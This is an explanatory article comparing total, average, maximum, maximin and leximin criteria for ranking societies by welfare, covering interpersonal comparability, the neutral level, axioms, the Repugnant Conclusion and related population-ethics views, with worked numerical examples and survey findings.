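# Total, average, maximum and leximin: four ways to judge how well off a society is

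## What the criteria compare, and where they disagree

A social welfare criterion is a rule for ranking societies by how well their members' lives go. Four simple criteria use the sum of everyone's welfare, the average, the welfare of the best-off person, or the welfare of the worst-off person. Economists study them in social choice theory, which concerns how to combine many people's interests into one judgement. Philosophers study them in ethics, especially in population ethics, which deals with choices that change how many people will ever live.

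Jeremy Bentham popularised judging a society by the sum of its members' well-being in the eighteenth century, and this remains the core of utilitarianism. Concern for the worst-off person became central to the debate with John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Judging a society by its happiest member has far fewer supporters, though *On the Justice of Decision Rules* includes it among three prominent ideals of justice, alongside utilitarianism and concern for the worst-off.

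If two societies have the same number of people and everyone is better off in one of them, all four rules rank that society higher. The rules disagree about trade-offs, especially about how to weigh many moderately good lives against a few very happy ones.

### A society as a list of numbers

All the rules describe a society as a list of numbers, one for each person, so (3, 9, 1, 7) describes four people. Each number is a welfare level, which measures how well that person's whole life goes for that person. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, interpret welfare broadly to include enjoyment, freedom from pain, health, length of life, autonomy, accomplishment and good relationships. They distinguish welfare from preference because people can want what is bad for them when they lack information or reason badly, and can want things for somebody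 else's sake.

The list records only people's welfare, not how they came to have it, so a man who gambled away a fortune and a man who lost one to thieves count the same if their lives go equally well. The view that only welfare matters in ranking societies is called welfarism. *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) credits the word to the economist John Hicks, who coined it as a critic of the idea. Moulin, in *Cardinal Welfarism*, lists the neglect of personal responsibility among the main objections to it. Other critics think society should care about people's opportunities for welfare and leave the use of those opportunities to them.

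Blackorby and colleagues reply that welfarists can value freedom a great deal for what it adds to people's lives. They add that someone who prefers a different measure of advantage, such as one that combines achievements with opportunities, can use it in the same formulas. Much of the argument over sums, averages and extremes therefore still applies for readers who reject welfarism.

### What the numbers have to mean

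Writing down numbers is easy. The rules make sense only if the numbers carry certain information, and different rules need different information.

Suppose Ann and Ben face two options, P = (1, 25) and Q = (9, 16), with Ann's level first. Moving from P to Q, Ann gains 8 and Ben loses 9, so the total is higher in P, at 26 against 25. Ann is the worst-off person in both options, and she is better off in Q, with 9 against 1.

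Now suppose that nobody can say whether Ann's scale starts at the same point as Ben's. Adding 20 to Ann's level in both options would then describe the facts equally well, making P (21, 25) and Q (29, 16). Moving from P to Q still gives Ann 8 more and Ben 9 less, so P still has the higher total by one point. But the worst-off person now has 21 in P and 16 in Q, so ranking the options by the worst-off person now puts P first instead of Q, although nothing in either life has changed. Ranking them by the best-off person now puts Q first instead of P. Both rules need welfare *levels* that we can compare between people.

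Adding up welfare makes sense only if we can compare *gains and losses* between people. Suppose we can compare levels, but the distances between them have no meaning. Then we can relabel the levels however we like, as long as we keep their order and make the same change to everyone's numbers. Taking square roots, for example, turns P into (1, 5) and Q into (3, 4). The worst-off person still does better in Q, and the best-off person still does better in P, but Q now has the larger sum, 7 to 6.

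Blackorby and colleagues state this exactly. If gains and losses are comparable but levels are not, we may replace each person's number u with a + bu, where b is positive and the same for everyone but a may differ between people. If levels are comparable too, a must also be the same for everyone. The examples below assume that levels, gains and losses are all comparable.

That is a large assumption, and economists have long distrusted it. Kenneth Arrow built social choice theory on individual preferences alone, with no comparisons between people, and proved that on that basis no method of combining preferences could meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Amartya Sen reopened the subject in 1970 by allowing comparisons. Arrow did not dismiss every comparison, though. As d'Aspremont and Gevers recount, he discussed judgements of "extended sympathy", which compare levels of well-being,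 such as the judgement that it is better to be myself in one situation than to be you in another.

The newest work concerns gains and losses. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) call people's utilities comparable when a common unit exists for all of them. In the simplest case, the unit is a good of which one more portion adds exactly one point to each person's utility, whatever else that person has. Their theory also covers more abstract units, and it needs only facts about people's preferences. Choosing a unit fixes each person's utility only up to an added constant, so it supports sums but does not help with rules that compare levels. Caradonna and Raines also do not claim that the resulting numbers reflect what people feel. Their result establishes when a planner may treat two people's gains as equal, but does not show that the gains are equal. Anyone who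 thinks comparisons between people are meaningless has to reject all the rules.

### The neutral level

The numbers also need a zero, which by convention is the neutral level. A life above it is worth living for the person who lives it, and a life below it is not. Brown (2023), in *Better than nothing*, explains that without a zero, comparing the total welfare of populations of different sizes has no definite answer.

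A neutral life is hard to define. Brown considers three common definitions. Under one, a life is good if living it is better for the person than never existing. But someone who never exists has no life to compare, and many philosophers, including Brown, think the comparison is meaningless.

One could instead call a life good if it contains more good than bad, but a "good" life could then be worse than a "bad" one. Suppose a unit of pain counts twice as much as a unit of pleasure. A life with 12 units of pleasure and 8 of pain then has a value of 12 − 16 = −4, and a life with 1 unit of pleasure and 2 of pain has a value of 1 − 4 = −3. If we count units, the first life is "good" and the second is "bad", although the first has the lower value.

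Another option is to set zero at the value of an empty life, such as one spent in a permanent coma. This handles the pain example correctly, since both lives fall below zero. It fails for people who think a life without pleasure is bad, and for theories of welfare that do not add up a life's value from good and bad parts. Brown allows that it may work well enough for those who do accept such parts. No definition so far works for every theory of welfare.

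### The criteria

A society has n people with welfare levels u₁, u₂, …, uₙ. The same levels sorted from lowest to highest are u₍₁₎, u₍₂₎, …, u₍ₙ₎.

| Criterion | One society is better than another if… | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Total | its welfare levels add up to more | u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ |
| Average | its total welfare per person is higher | (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n |
| Maximum | its best-off person is better off | max(u₁, …, uₙ) = u₍ₙ₎ |
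| Maximin | its worst-off person is better off | min(u₁, …, uₙ) = u₍₁₎ |
| Leximin | its worst-off person is better off or, in a tie, its second worst-off person, and so on | u is better than v if u₍ₖ₎ > v₍ₖ₎ at the first rank k where they differ |

The maximum criterion is also called maximax, and *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) calls it "elitist". Its tie-breaking version, leximax, compares the highest levels first, then the second highest if those tie, and so on. Leximin, a name Sen coined, does the same starting from the lowest levels. To compare (9, 2, 4) with (20, 3, 2) by leximin, put each list in rising order, which gives (2, 4, 9) and (2, 3, 20). The lowest levels tie at 2, and the second lowest are 4 and 3, so (9, 2, 4) is better regardless of the 20 in the other list.

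The total, the average, the maximum and maximin each give a society a score, while leximin only compares one society with another. Moulin notes that a single score can represent most of the important rankings, but that leximin is an exception.

### Three societies of four people

Here the same four people exist in every option, which makes this a fixed-population comparison.

| Society | Welfare levels | Total | Average | Best-off | Worst-off |
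|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 | 5 | 5 | **5** |
| Y | 4, 4, 4, 9 | **21** | **5.25** | 9 | 4 |
| Z | 1, 1, 1, 15 | 18 | 4.5 | **15** | 1 |

The total gives the order Y, X, Z. Leximin and maximin both give X, Y, Z. The maximum gives Z, Y, X, the reverse of leximin.

The changes from one society to the next explain the rankings. From X to Y, three people lose 1 point each and one person gains 4, so the total rises by 1 and Y ranks above X. From Y to Z, three people lose 3 points each and one person gains 6, so the total falls by 3 and Z ranks below Y. Under the total criterion, a point gained by one person offsets a point lost by another, so one very happy life can outweigh several moderate ones if the gain exceeds the combined losses.

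Leximin and the maximum have no such rate. If the happiest person in Y went from 9 to 9,000, leximin would still rank X first, because someone in Y has 4. The maximum would still rank Z first if the other three people in Y went from 4 to 8.9, because nobody in Y would reach 15. Neither ranking depends on how many people lose out.

The average agrees with the total throughout the table, and it always will when the population is fixed, because dividing both societies' totals by the same n does not change which is larger. Much of the literature therefore does not distinguish the two, which matters only when n varies. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026), for example, writes the utilitarian ranking as an average over n people.

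### Five conditions a criterion might meet

Social choice theorists usually argue about criteria using axioms, general conditions one might want any ranking to satisfy. Most of these arguments rely on five axioms, each of which can be illustrated with two people. The definitions below follow the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025), except where noted.

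*Anonymity* requires that it make no difference who has which level, so (3, 8) and (8, 3) are equally good. Every criterion in the table of definitions satisfies it.

*Strong Pareto* requires that a society is better if someone is better off and nobody is worse off, so (3, 9) should rank above (3, 8). Under maximin they tie, because the worst-off person has 3 in both. Under the maximum, (4, 8) and (3, 8) tie at 8, although (4, 8) should rank higher. Leximin ranks both pairs correctly because it compares the worst-off people first and, if they tie, compares the next worst-off.

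*Separability* requires that people whose welfare is the same in both options do not affect which option is better. Suppose Ann has 5 in one option and 4 in the other, and Ben's level is the same in both. If Ben has 7, maximin ranks (5, 7) above (4, 7), but if he has 2, it ranks (5, 2) and (4, 2) equally, so its ranking depends on Ben's level, which violates separability. The maximum also violates it, with a tie when Ben has 7 and a strict ranking when he has 2. The total and leximin rank the option where Ann has 5 higher in both cases.

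*Continuity* requires that sufficiently small changes in welfare levels never reverse a strict ranking. Leximin violates this requirement because it ranks (3, 9) above (3, 5), but any loss to the first person in (3, 9), however small, reverses the ranking. For example, it ranks (2.999, 9) below (3, 5). The total criterion still ranks (2.999, 9) higher, since its total is 11.999 and the total of (3, 5) is 8.

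Under the *Pigou–Dalton transfer principle*, taking some welfare from a better-off person and giving the same amount to a worse-off person is an improvement if it shrinks the gap between them and affects nobody else. So (5, 7) is better than (2, 10). The total ranks the two equally, at 12 each, and the maximum ranks the transfer as a loss, since the top level drops from 10 to 7. Moulin states a weaker version, which requires only that the transfer never makes things worse. The total and maximin both satisfy this version. Maximin can still fail the stronger one when a third person is at the bottom. For example, it ranks (1, 2, 10) and (1, 5, 7) equally.

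| Criterion (fixed population) | Anonymity | Strong Pareto | Separability | Continuity | Pigou–Dalton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total and average | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak version only |
| Maximum | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Maximin | Yes | No | No | Yes | Weak version only |
| Leximin | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Leximin does better than maximin on three of the conditions in the table, but it fails continuity, which maximin satisfies. The choice between leximin and the total depends on whether one objects more to leximin's sudden reversals or to the total's indifference to inequality. How much weight a failed axiom deserves is a separate question. Theorists have also started from the axioms one accepts and derived criteria from them.

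### Four societies of different sizes

In population ethics, the number of people who exist can differ between outcomes. Everyone in the following four societies has a life worth living, so none of the disagreement is about bad lives.

| Society | Who lives there | People | Total | Average | Best-off | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | nine people at 80, one at 10 | 10 | 730 | **73** | 80 | 10 |
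| B | 1,000 people at 6 | 1,000 | **6,000** | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | one person at 100, 99 at 5 | 100 | 595 | 5.95 | **100** | 5 |
| D | 100 people at 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 40 | 40 | **40** |

Each measure has a different winner.

| Measure | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | B | D | A | C |
| Average | A | D | B | C |
| Best-off person | C | A | D | B |
| Worst-off person | D | A | B | C |

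The total puts B first because B has so many people. Nobody in B has more than 6 and nobody in D has less than 40, but B has ten times as many people as D. With enough people, a society can have the highest total even if every life in it is barely above zero, which is the source of what Derek Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. The average puts A first, even though A has only ten people, because it ignores population size. C comes first by the maximum, which counts only its one person at 100, and last by every other criterion, because the other 99 people are at 5.

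D ranks first on the last measure only because A includes one person at 10. Without that person, A would have nine people at 80, each twice as well off as anyone in D. Yet the person at 10 has a life worth living and takes nothing from the other nine. It is unsettled whether a rule about the worst-off should work this way when population sizes differ. Zuber (2018) observes in *Population-adjusted egalitarianism* that it is unclear how to apply maximin and leximin in such cases, since the usual definitions compare people rank by rank and the smaller population has no one at some ranks. The table uses the simplest method, which is to compare the lowest levels directly. These all differ, so there are no ties to break.

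When population size varies, the total and the average can disagree, and only the total remains separable. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) extends separability to these cases by requiring that, in comparing two societies, one should be able to ignore any group that exists in both with the same welfare levels. Suppose the first society has one person at 6 and the second has two people at 5. The average favours the first, by 6 to 5. If we add to both societies ten distant people at 2, whom the choice does not affect, the averages become 26/11 (about 2.36) and 30/12 (2.5), so the average now favours the second. The total favours the second in both cases.

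The total has its own weakness here, because it depends on where the zero is set. If we learned that we had set the neutral level 3 points too low, every level in the table would have to drop by 3. The averages, highest levels and lowest levels would also drop by 3, so their rankings would stay the same. But the total for B would fall from 6,000 to 3,000, while the total for D would fall only from 4,000 to 3,700, making D the better society by this criterion. A shift of about 2.2 points is enough to reach the point where the order switches, on a scale where people's levels run as high as 100. No shift could change the order of the totals in the table of X, Y and Z, because every society there would lose the same amount.

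Survey evidence does little to settle where the neutral level lies. *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) collects survey estimates and puts them on a wellbeing scale from 0 to 10, where they range from 0.56 to 6.05 and average 2.82. Much of the spread comes from the wording of the questions. In one British pilot survey, respondents put the point at which life stops being worth living at 1.26, while a question about the balance between satisfied and dissatisfied produced 5.30. The samples are mostly small, and the questions are about how satisfied people are at a given time rather than the welfare of a whole life.

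The choice of neutral level has large effects even in simple calculations. Dupret and Plant take someone who would live another 30 years at 7 out of 10. Saving that life is worth (7 − 5) × 30 = 60 points if the neutral level is 5, and (7 − 2) × 30 = 150 points if it is 2. They doubt that more surveys alone can settle where the neutral level is, since the answer may depend on what welfare is. On a scale of happiness, the middle is a natural place for it, while on a scale of life satisfaction, it may be up to each person to decide.

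## The total: adding up everyone's welfare

Under the total criterion, the distribution of welfare in a fixed population doesn't matter, so (19, 2) ranks above (10, 10). Utilitarians can still argue for taking from the rich to help the poor, as they often have, because income and welfare are different things.

### Income and welfare

Extra income usually benefits a person less the more they already have. *In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008) gives the example of $100, which a poor man may spend on food that keeps him alive and a rich man on a silver-plated back scratcher. Economists call this pattern diminishing returns, and in simple cases it is enough to make the total criterion favour equal incomes.

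Suppose a person's welfare is the square root of their income in thousands of dollars, and Ann and Ben share $180,000. If Ann gets $144,000 and Ben gets $36,000, their welfare levels are 12 and 6, for a total of 18. An even split gives each of them 9.49, for a total of 18.97. This is the highest possible total because moving money from one to the other would then lower the giver's welfare by more than it raised the receiver's, not because the total gives any weight to equality itself.

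This result depends on Ann and Ben being alike. Suppose instead that Ann gets twice as much welfare as Ben from any given income, perhaps because Ben has a chronic illness.

| Ann's income | Ben's income | Ann's welfare | Ben's welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $144,000 | $36,000 | 24 | 6 | **30** |
| $90,000 | $90,000 | 18.97 | 9.49 | 28.46 |
| $36,000 | $144,000 | 12 | 12 | 24 |

The total is now highest when Ann gets four times Ben's income, although she would be better off than him even with equal incomes. Abba Lerner argued in *The Economics of Control* (1944) that a planner cannot tell who gets more out of money, and that an even split therefore gives the highest expected total. His argument supports equal incomes only while the planner lacks this information, and a planner can easily see that someone has a chronic illness that limits what they get out of money.

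Huemer points out that an extra dollar matters less to a rich person because it adds less to their welfare, whereas an extra point of welfare counts the same no matter who gets it. So the utilitarian argument for equal incomes, which relies on the diminishing returns of money, doesn't support equal welfare.

### The utility monster

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick described a more extreme case than that of Ann and Ben. He imagined a "utility monster", a being that gains far more welfare from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Suppose that 1,000 people and one monster each have a welfare of 50, for a total of 50,050. If the people hand over nearly everything they have, they drop to 1 and the monster rises to 60,000. The total is now 61,000, so by the total criterion the sacrifice is an improvement, even though everyone except the monster is much worse off.

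The objection works only if the utility monster is immune to diminishing returns and there is no limit to how well a life can go. If the best possible life were at 100, a monster starting from 50 could gain only 50 points, just enough to offset a one-point loss to each of 50 people. Derek Parfit replied in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that we cannot imagine, even dimly, a life millions of times as worth living as our own, so we should not put much trust in our reaction to the case. But he thought this reply was not available when the welfare is spread over a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living, since we know roughly what such a life would be like and can suppose that there are many of them.

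A utilitarian can also accept the sacrifice because, by stipulation, the monster gains more than everyone else loses in total. This position is consistent, but few non-utilitarians will find it persuasive, and many will say it is a mistake to weigh the monster's gain against everyone else's combined losses.

### The separateness of persons

John Rawls gave the best-known statement of that complaint. A person can sensibly accept a bad hour at the dentist to avoid a worse month later. Rawls argued that utilitarians extend this reasoning from one life to a whole society, as if all its members were a single person, and so utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

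Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, distinguish several complaints that go by this name. One is about compensation. Someone who endures pain at the dentist benefits later, but someone who suffers for another person's sake gets nothing back. As Nozick wrote of such a person, "his is the only life he has". Utilitarians answer that the people who would benefit also have only one life each. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer add that anyone who supports taxing high earners to help people in need already accepts uncompensated costs. R. M. Hare argued that equal concern for everyone just means giving equal weight to everyone's interests, which a sum does.

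Another complaint is that utilitarians treat people as replaceable containers of welfare. Chappell and Meissner imagine Connie, who has enough antidote to save one of two poisoned people. Total welfare will be the same whichever one she saves, so she feels as indifferent as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Her reaction is wrong, and Chappell's explanation is that she treats the sum as what matters, when each person's welfare is a distinct good. She should feel torn. Similarly, an art lover who values every painting in a collection for itself may still use one to smother a fire that would destroy five others, and regret the loss.

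This seems right about Connie, but it only addresses attitudes. A utilitarian who feels the proper regret for the loser still ranks (19, 2) above (10, 10), and that regret gives anyone who objected to the ranking no reason to stop objecting. Hare's reply does address the ranking, but it assumes that equal concern means giving equal weight to equal gains, which those who favour the worst-off deny.

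### Letting the number of people vary

Henry Sidgwick saw in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that utilitarians had to choose between the total and the average once population size could change, and he chose the total. He reasoned that if additional people would be happy on the whole, their happiness should be weighed against any loss to existing people. He concluded that population should grow until the number of people multiplied by their average happiness is as large as possible, even if the average falls.

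Consider an island where crowding costs everyone a tenth of a point per inhabitant, so that n people each live at 100 − n/10.

| Inhabitants | Level of each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 9,000 |
| 500 | 50 | **25,000** |
| 600 | 40 | 24,000 |

Sidgwick's rule puts the best population at 500. One more person would add 49.9 points to the total but lower the welfare of the other 500 people by a tenth of a point each, or 50 points in all. The average is highest when the island is nearly empty.

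On this island, maximising the total gives everyone a decent life, with a welfare of 50, because crowding makes many people worse off. The well-known problem with maximising the total arises when the population can grow without limit.

### The Repugnant Conclusion

Ten billion people at welfare level 100 have a total of one trillion. Ten trillion people at 0.1 have the same total, so any larger population at 0.1 is better by the total criterion. In general, M people at a low positive level e have a higher total than N people at a high level h whenever M is greater than N × h/e, and some M is large enough however small e is.

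This is the Repugnant Conclusion. *Totalism without Repugnance* (Nebel, 2022) suggests picturing the large population as oysters or newborn infants whose short lives contain only mild pleasure. Parfit compared the combined happiness of such a population to the milk in a vast heap of bottles with one drop in each.

Some utilitarians reject the calculation itself. John Q (2023), in *Against the Repugnant Conclusion*, says that utility is a theoretical construct for comparing ways to distribute a community's resources, and that nobody has a number in their head for others to add up. If so, multiplying ten trillion by 0.1 is meaningless, but so is Sidgwick's multiplication, and the criterion can no longer rank societies of different sizes. Others deny that one outcome can be better than another in any impersonal sense. Parfit (2016) answered that, on this view, a world in which everyone suffers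 would be no worse than one in which everyone has a very good life, which he called another repugnant conclusion.

### The mere addition argument

Giving up the total criterion does not avoid the problem, because the same conclusion follows from premises that do not assume that criterion. Parfit's original argument began with a "mere addition", in which people with lives worth living come into existence and nobody else is affected. Huemer strengthens the argument by letting the existing people gain as well.

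| World | Who lives there | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| A+ | the same million at 101, and 99 million more at 1 | 200 million | 2 |
| Z | the same 100 million people as in A+, all at 3 | 300 million | 3 |

A+ seems better than A, since everyone in A gains a point and the newcomers have lives worth living. Z seems better than A+, since it has the same people, a higher total and average, and everyone has equal welfare. If Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A. But Z is a large population with low welfare, compared with A's small population of people with excellent lives. The same steps work with larger populations and lower welfare levels, so anyone who wants to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion must reject a premise.

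| Premise | Who rejects it |
|---|---|
| It is an improvement to benefit everyone who exists and add people whose lives are worth living | Supporters of the average, of a critical level above zero, or of theories in which extra lives count for less as the population grows |
| With the same people, it is an improvement if the total, the average and equality all rise | Parfit, in a view he called perfectionism; supporters of the maximum |
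| If Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, Z is better than A (transitivity) | Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels; Jan Narveson's view also conflicts with it |

Most opponents attack the step from A to A+. Averaging puts A+ far below A, because the average drops from 100 to 2. Huemer defends the step by arguing that everyone in A+ has reason to be glad of it. The original million are happier than they would have been, and the others would rather live at 1 than not live. Some philosophers reply that never existing cannot be worse for anyone, so the newcomers' welfare should not count. That reply does not defeat the step, because the original million gain anyway.

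In the step from A+ to Z, the welfare of the best-off people falls from 101 to 3. Parfit came to think that losing the best things in life makes an outcome worse even if the people affected gain a great deal on balance. His example was a world that loses Mozart's music. He admitted that this view sometimes seemed crazy to him. Huemer objects that Haydn is only slightly inferior to Mozart, other composers are only slightly inferior to Haydn, and so on down to Enya, so it is hard to see which step involves a loss that nothing can make up for.

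Denying transitivity means accepting each comparison but rejecting the inference that Z is better than A. Narveson holds that a world is better only if it is better *for* someone. Z is much worse than A for the original million, and the other 99 million have no welfare in A to compare with their welfare in Z, so on this view A is better than Z. Together with the two steps above, this produces a circle in which Z is better than A+, A+ is better than A, and A is better than Z. Someone with these preferences who starts with A+ will pay a little to swap it for Z, then pay again to swap Z for A, and again to swap A for A+, ending up where they started with less money.

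There are other arguments like Huemer's. Budolfson and Spears (2022) observe in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology* that formal proofs have established that nobody can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion without rejecting something else.

### Accepting the conclusion

Huemer and Torbjörn Tännsjö both accept the conclusion that Z is better than A. Huemer argues that the only thing counting against the premises is a strong feeling that Z is worse, and that there are reasons to distrust this feeling. When we compare the two worlds, we tend to ask which we would rather live in, which ignores how many people get to live. We cannot picture large numbers, so a million and a billion feel much alike. We are also bad at compounding small amounts. If you could fold a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick in half fifty times, it would be about 18 million miles thick,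 but hardly anyone guesses more than a hundred feet. Finally, it is hard to imagine the difference between a life at 1 and a life at −1.

Parfit replied to the point about large numbers that people who reject the conclusion believe *no* number of barely worthwhile lives would be better than many very good ones. They can understand and hold that belief without picturing any particular number. This is a fair reply, but it does not show that the belief is reliable. Someone who underestimates compounding could also be confident that no number of folds would make the paper thick enough to reach the moon.

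Tännsjö's defence is that privileged people in rich societies typically have lives only barely worth living, so Z would be a world of lives much like theirs. The survey estimates of the neutral level that Dupret and Plant collected give this claim little support. People in rich countries commonly rate their own lives at six or seven out of ten, and only the very highest estimates of the neutral level come close to that. Nebel points out that the total criterion also implies that, for any number of people tortured all their lives, some larger number of lives just below neutral would be worse. If ordinary affluent lives are barely above neutral, then lives just below neutral are only slightly worse than those. So the higher we set the standard for a life worth living, the harder this implication is to believe.

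Huemer also argues directly that having more people can make up for a lower level of welfare per person. Suppose you spend five minutes eating a sandwich while watching a music video, and each pleasure adds 10 points to your welfare level, for a total of 20. If neither pleasure affects the other, having them one after the other, at 10 points for ten minutes, would be just as good. Huemer argues that it would also be just as good if you had the video and somebody else had the sandwich, each at 10 points for five minutes. This change doubles the number of people and halves each person's level without making the outcome worse, and repeating it enough times brings the level as low as you like.

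The weak point is the move from ten minutes for one person to five minutes each for two people, particularly if the second person exists only to eat the sandwich. Huemer thinks the two cases are equally good because they contain equally good stretches of experience. Anyone who thinks the separateness of persons matters will deny that stretches of experience are what we should count.

A more modest defence is that the Repugnant Conclusion, true or false, should not decide which theory we accept. In 2021, Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues agreed in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, a joint statement with 29 signatories, that a theory of population ethics can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion, and that avoiding it should no longer be the field's central goal. They took no position on whether the conclusion is true, and their reasons for agreeing differed. Some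 distrust the intuition that it is repugnant. Others think such large populations could never exist, so rival theories may have the same implications for every choice anyone will face. Others doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear meaning outside a particular context.

They argue that averaging also has repugnant results when new people join an existing population. Suppose that 100 people live at −10, and that we can add either one person with an excellent life, at 100, or 900 people whose lives are only slightly good, at 0.1. Adding the one person raises the average to about −8.9, while adding the 900 raises it to about −0.9, so adding the 900 is better by the average. Adding the one person is better by the total, which would be −900 rather than −910.

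The list of signatories does not show how widely their view is held in the field, because it includes only people who agreed to sign. Their arguments do weaken the most common reason for dismissing the total criterion, which is that it has a repugnant implication. If the rival criteria also have repugnant implications, this one is not enough by itself to rule out the total criterion.

### Raising the critical level

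Another response keeps the sum and changes what each person contributes to it. In critical-level utilitarianism, which Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson have defended, a person contributes their welfare level minus a fixed critical level c:

(u₁ − c) + (u₂ − c) + … + (uₙ − c)

If c is zero, this is the total criterion. In a fixed population the choice of c never affects the ranking.

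If c is 5, each of the ten billion people at 100 contributes 95, while each person at 0.1 subtracts 4.9, so no number of people at 0.1 is better. The rule remains separable, because a person's contribution does not depend on anyone else. The Repugnant Conclusion returns in a milder form for lives just above the critical level. Ten billion people at 100 contribute 950 billion points in total, and more than 9.5 trillion people at 5.1 contribute more. Raising c makes the lives just above it better and the result easier to accept.

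The problem arises with people between 0 and c. Someone at 4 has a life worth living and takes nothing from anyone else, yet adding them makes the world worse by one point. Adding 20 such people lowers the total by 20 points, while adding one person at −10 lowers it by only 15. It is therefore better to add the person with the bad life, which is an instance of the Sadistic Conclusion. Huemer gives a stronger version. A million tormented people at −100 are worth −105 million points, and 22 million people at 0.1 are worth −107.8 million, so a world of lives worth living ranks below a world of torment. Huemer finds this much harder to believe than the Repugnant Conclusion, and it is difficult to disagree. Raising c makes the problem worse, since more good lives then count as losses.

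Blackorby and colleagues have also considered using a range of critical levels, say from 0 to 10, and calling one society better only if it comes out ahead at every level in the range. Twenty trillion people at 0.1 beat ten billion at 100 if the critical level is 0 but lose if it is 10, so neither society is better and the Repugnant Conclusion does not follow. Neither is better when the 22 million slight lives are compared with the million tormented ones, either. This is only a small improvement on ranking the tormented lives higher, because the rule still cannot rank them lower.

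### When small goods never add up to a great one

Every calculation so far has represented a life's welfare as a single number, and the results depend heavily on that assumption. For any two positive numbers, enough copies of the smaller add up to more than the larger, which mathematicians call the Archimedean property. Nebel still adds up welfare but doesn't represent each life's welfare as a single number.

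The motivation comes from a case about one person, in which the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart compared a million years of knowledge, virtue, love and pleasure with an oyster-like life that has barely any consciousness and very slightly more pleasure than pain. He concluded that the oyster-like life would be better if it lasted long enough. Many people cannot believe this, and Nebel suggests they are right, because the excellent life contains goods of a different kind.

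So Nebel gives each life two numbers, one for important goods, which might include friendship and knowledge, and one for trivial goods, such as mild sensory pleasures. A society's total has two parts, the sum of each kind. The simplest way to compare two totals is to compare the important goods first and use the trivial ones only to break ties. Under this rule, a single excellent life would be better than any number of slight ones, and the tiniest gain in important goods would justify any loss of trivial goods. Nebel finds this too extreme and introduces thresholds.

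Suppose an excellent life contains one important point and a slight life contains one trivial point. A population that leads by more than 1,000 important points always ranks higher. A population with a smaller lead ranks higher only if the other population is ahead by fewer than 50 trivial points for each important point it trails by.

| Excellent lives | Slight lives | Which is better? |
|---|---|---|
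| 1,001 | any number | the excellent lives |
| 10 | 400 | the excellent lives |
| 10 | 600 | neither, and they are not equally good |
| 10 | 10 trillion | neither, and they are not equally good |

No number of lives with slight welfare is better than even one excellent life. Enough excellent lives are better than any number of lives with slight welfare, but a few excellent lives may not be better, only not worse.

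The ranking must have gaps if the view is to stay separable and transitive. Suppose we could compare any two populations, and a million slight lives were at least as good as one excellent life. By separability, we could replace one excellent life with a million slight ones without making things worse, whoever else exists. By transitivity, two million slight lives would then be at least as good as two excellent ones, and enough slight lives would be at least as good as ten billion excellent ones. To avoid this conclusion without making a single excellent life better than any number of slight ones, Nebel has to say that some populations cannot be ranked. In a footnote, Nebel reports having since come to "serious doubts" that such incomparability is possible, which is a problem for a theory that depends on it.

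Gradual change also poses a problem. In a long line of lives running from excellent to slight, each only marginally worse than the one before, there must be some life that is better than any number of lives like the next one, although the two are almost identical. Nebel answers that "excellent" is a vague word, and that we face the same puzzle when asking which grain turns a few grains of sand into a heap. The reply is reasonable, but the theory still gives enormous weight to a boundary that nobody can locate. Nor can the theory be accepted by anyone who thinks welfare is just pleasure of various intensities, with no pleasure in a class of its own.

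Nebel's view also has trouble with risk. If one charity will certainly give lollipops to millions of people and another has a tiny chance of freeing a number of enslaved children, the view always permits choosing the second, however small the chance and however many people would get lollipops. Nebel concedes that this is more permissive than seems plausible, but points out that the ordinary total also handles risk badly. A gamble with a 99% chance of producing ten billion people at −100 and a 1% chance of producing two quadrillion people at 0.1 has a higher expected total than a guarantee of ten billion people at 100.

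### What surveys find

Much of the argument depends on intuitions, so it matters whether people outside philosophy share them. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine online experiments with 5,776 participants, nearly all of them American. Four of the experiments set the total against the average. Participants compared imaginary civilisations whose happiness was given on a scale from −100 to 100, and were told to assume no overcrowding or shortage of resources. They answered on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant indifference.

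When two happy civilisations differed only in size, 402 participants mildly preferred the larger one, with a mean of 4.39. The preference weakened as the populations grew, and it reversed, to 3.71, when the choice was between one billion people and ten billion. When the totals were equal, as with 4,000 people with happiness at 60 and 6,000 at 40, another 427 participants clearly preferred fewer and happier people, with a mean of 2.28. Fewer than half of these participants recognised that the totals were equal, but those who answered all the arithmetic questions correctly showed the same pattern.

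In the most telling experiment, the total and the average favoured different options. Participants chose between a civilisation of 1,000 people at a happiness level of 100 and a larger, less happy one. The researchers told some participants to follow their gut and others to reflect. A mean response below 4 indicates a preference for the smaller civilisation.

| Larger civilisation | Its total, compared with the thousand's | Mean, gut reaction | Mean, reflection |
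|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 people at 90 | 90 times | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 people at 70 | 70 times | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 people at 50 | 50 times | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million people at 50 | 500 times | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion people at 50 | 500,000 times | 2.91 | 3.55 |

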